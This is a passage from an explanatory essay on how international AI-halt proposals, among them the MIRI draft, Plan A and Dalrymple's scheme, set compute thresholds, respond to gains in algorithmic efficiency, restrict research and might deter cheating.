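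Better data may matter more than either innovation. Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for most of the gains, and notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which algorithms that help only at large scale can't easily explain. If data is the main source of the gains, a cap on training compute would slow progress less than Gundlach and colleagues hope.

### How the proposals would change their limits

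A compute limit would have to fall by 0.3 percent a day to keep restricting the same capabilities if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and by 0.6 percent a day if it grew tenfold. None of the proposals schedules such a reduction. In Dalrymple's 2023 scheme, the thresholds rise slightly every day, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

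If somebody published a method that needed a tenth of the usual compute, governments would have to lower the MIRI draft's strict threshold to 10²³ FLOP, its regulated threshold to 10²¹, and its limit on unmonitored hardware to fewer than two H100s to restore the draft's protection. There is a precedent for such a sudden gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, or roughly two years of progress at once.

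Dalrymple planned for this case by having a neutral international board of experts vote on cutting the thresholds after a discovery, under a very rapid procedure with fixed legal rules. The scheme is weaker against gradual progress, which may never produce a discovery big enough to prompt a vote. If the daily rise in the limit were 0.1 percent, for illustration, the limit would grow 44 percent in a year. If methods also became three times as efficient in that year, developers could legally use 4.3 times as much effective compute as before.

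Miotti's treaty guarantees only a yearly review. If the new method appeared the day after a review and nobody called an early one, a developer with 1,000 H100s could complete a dozen training runs at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP before the next review. Each run would produce a model that previously required 10²⁵ FLOP.

Aguirre would let an international agency lower or raise the cap. His high cap gives the agency more time, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes over nine months even on 100,000 H100s, and few developers could pay for one. But after a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a run the size of xAI's for Grok 4 would match one of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP today, so developers could do a great deal below the cap while the agency deliberated.

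The MIRI draft allows the fastest response, because the head of its technical body can use the 30-day emergency power on the same day if waiting would be a security risk. The power covers compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lasts longer than 30 days only if the United States and China both approve it. Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement, but here it can weaken the agreement. If the two countries disagree about how dangerous the new method is, the old, higher limit returns after 30 days. It would be safer for an emergency cut to stay in force until both agree to lift it.

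Thirty days is also too short for a change in cluster size. An emergency order covering everyone with more than one or two H100s would expire before most of them could comply, since even the draft's initial consolidation of chips may take 120 days.

The draft's list of approved techniques partly makes up for this, because an inspector would refuse any run above 10²² FLOP that used the new method, whatever the thresholds were. The danger would come from uninspected runs. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s could secretly perform 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, which with the new method would match a run at the strict threshold.

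Lower training limits would not help if the tenfold gain came from a better way of prompting existing models. The draft provides for regular tests that could detect such a gain, and for a review conference every three years. But the only remedy would be to control how people use those models, which the draft is designed to avoid.

### The dispute over restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think an agreement would fail without them. Steady progress would eventually make ordinary computers dangerous, a sudden discovery could undermine the thresholds with little warning, and an entirely different approach to AI might need hardly any compute.

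The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips. It exempts work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks. An international office would sort the restricted research into two categories. Governments would monitor research in the first category, and nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish research in the second.

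Scher and colleagues cite precedents for such secrecy, including the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. They also think the number of people to watch is manageable, because the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only a few hundred are essential. But they concede that a handful of people with common hardware could work on a different approach to AI unnoticed. If Epoch AI is right about data, the ban would also have to cover the companies that produce it, such as Surge AI, which reportedly has revenue of over $1 billion.

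A critic of Plan A argues in *AI 2040* that people cannot understand what is going on with AI without open, reproducible science, and praises the plan's publication requirement. The MIRI draft would do nearly the opposite by keeping the most important methods secret, although its technical body could inform the public if its head judged this necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Voters would have to trust the institution that enforces the halt to tell them whether it is still needed.

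Whether restrictions on algorithmic research are justified depends mostly on how long the halt is meant to last. If methods become three times as efficient each year, they will be nine times as efficient after two years, which governments could offset by lowering the compute limits. After ten years they will be 59,000 times as efficient, and lowering the limits could not offset that. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need some restrictions on research, which is plausible if progress is closer to the fast estimates. A halt of decades, as MIRI proposes, clearly needs them.

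### Holding back chips instead

Plan A restricts the algorithms that developers may use while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that this would make a collapse of the deal far more dangerous. He calculates from the plan's figures that compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's creators estimate that ten times as much compute makes a runaway improvement of AI by AI about five times as fast. At that rate, a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also start using every algorithm it had banned.

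Plan A relies on the threat of mutual destruction of compute to deter cheating. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. If either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's chips. Davidson doubts that the other country would carry out this threat. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike would also deter China from punishing an American violation, because China would then lose its own data centres. The plan exposes chip factories and robots in the same way, so carrying out the threat could destroy most of both economies.

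The problem is milder under the MIRI draft. The draft leaves existing chips in place, but its council could limit the production of new ones, and its research ban is meant to stop unused algorithms from accumulating.

Davidson leans towards the reverse of Plan A, in which the world would stop building chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through software. A collapse would then release much less stored-up progress. But Davidson acknowledges that adding compute is probably the safer way to improve AI, partly because developers can run large models that reason in readable text. Better algorithms are also more likely to leak to secret projects. Governments would still have to control research, because keeping software progress slow requires someone to decide which methods developers may use.

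Davidson's partial answer to leaks is to favour algorithms that work well only at large scale, because a small secret project could not exploit them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training compute allows. The closer the world is to that case, the better a freeze on chips would work, and the more dangerous Plan A's growing stock of chips would be if the deal collapsed.

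Nobody knows yet which route is safer, and Davidson thinks this favours starting with software. If that proved too risky, governments could build more chips later, but they would find it very hard to give up data centres they had already built.
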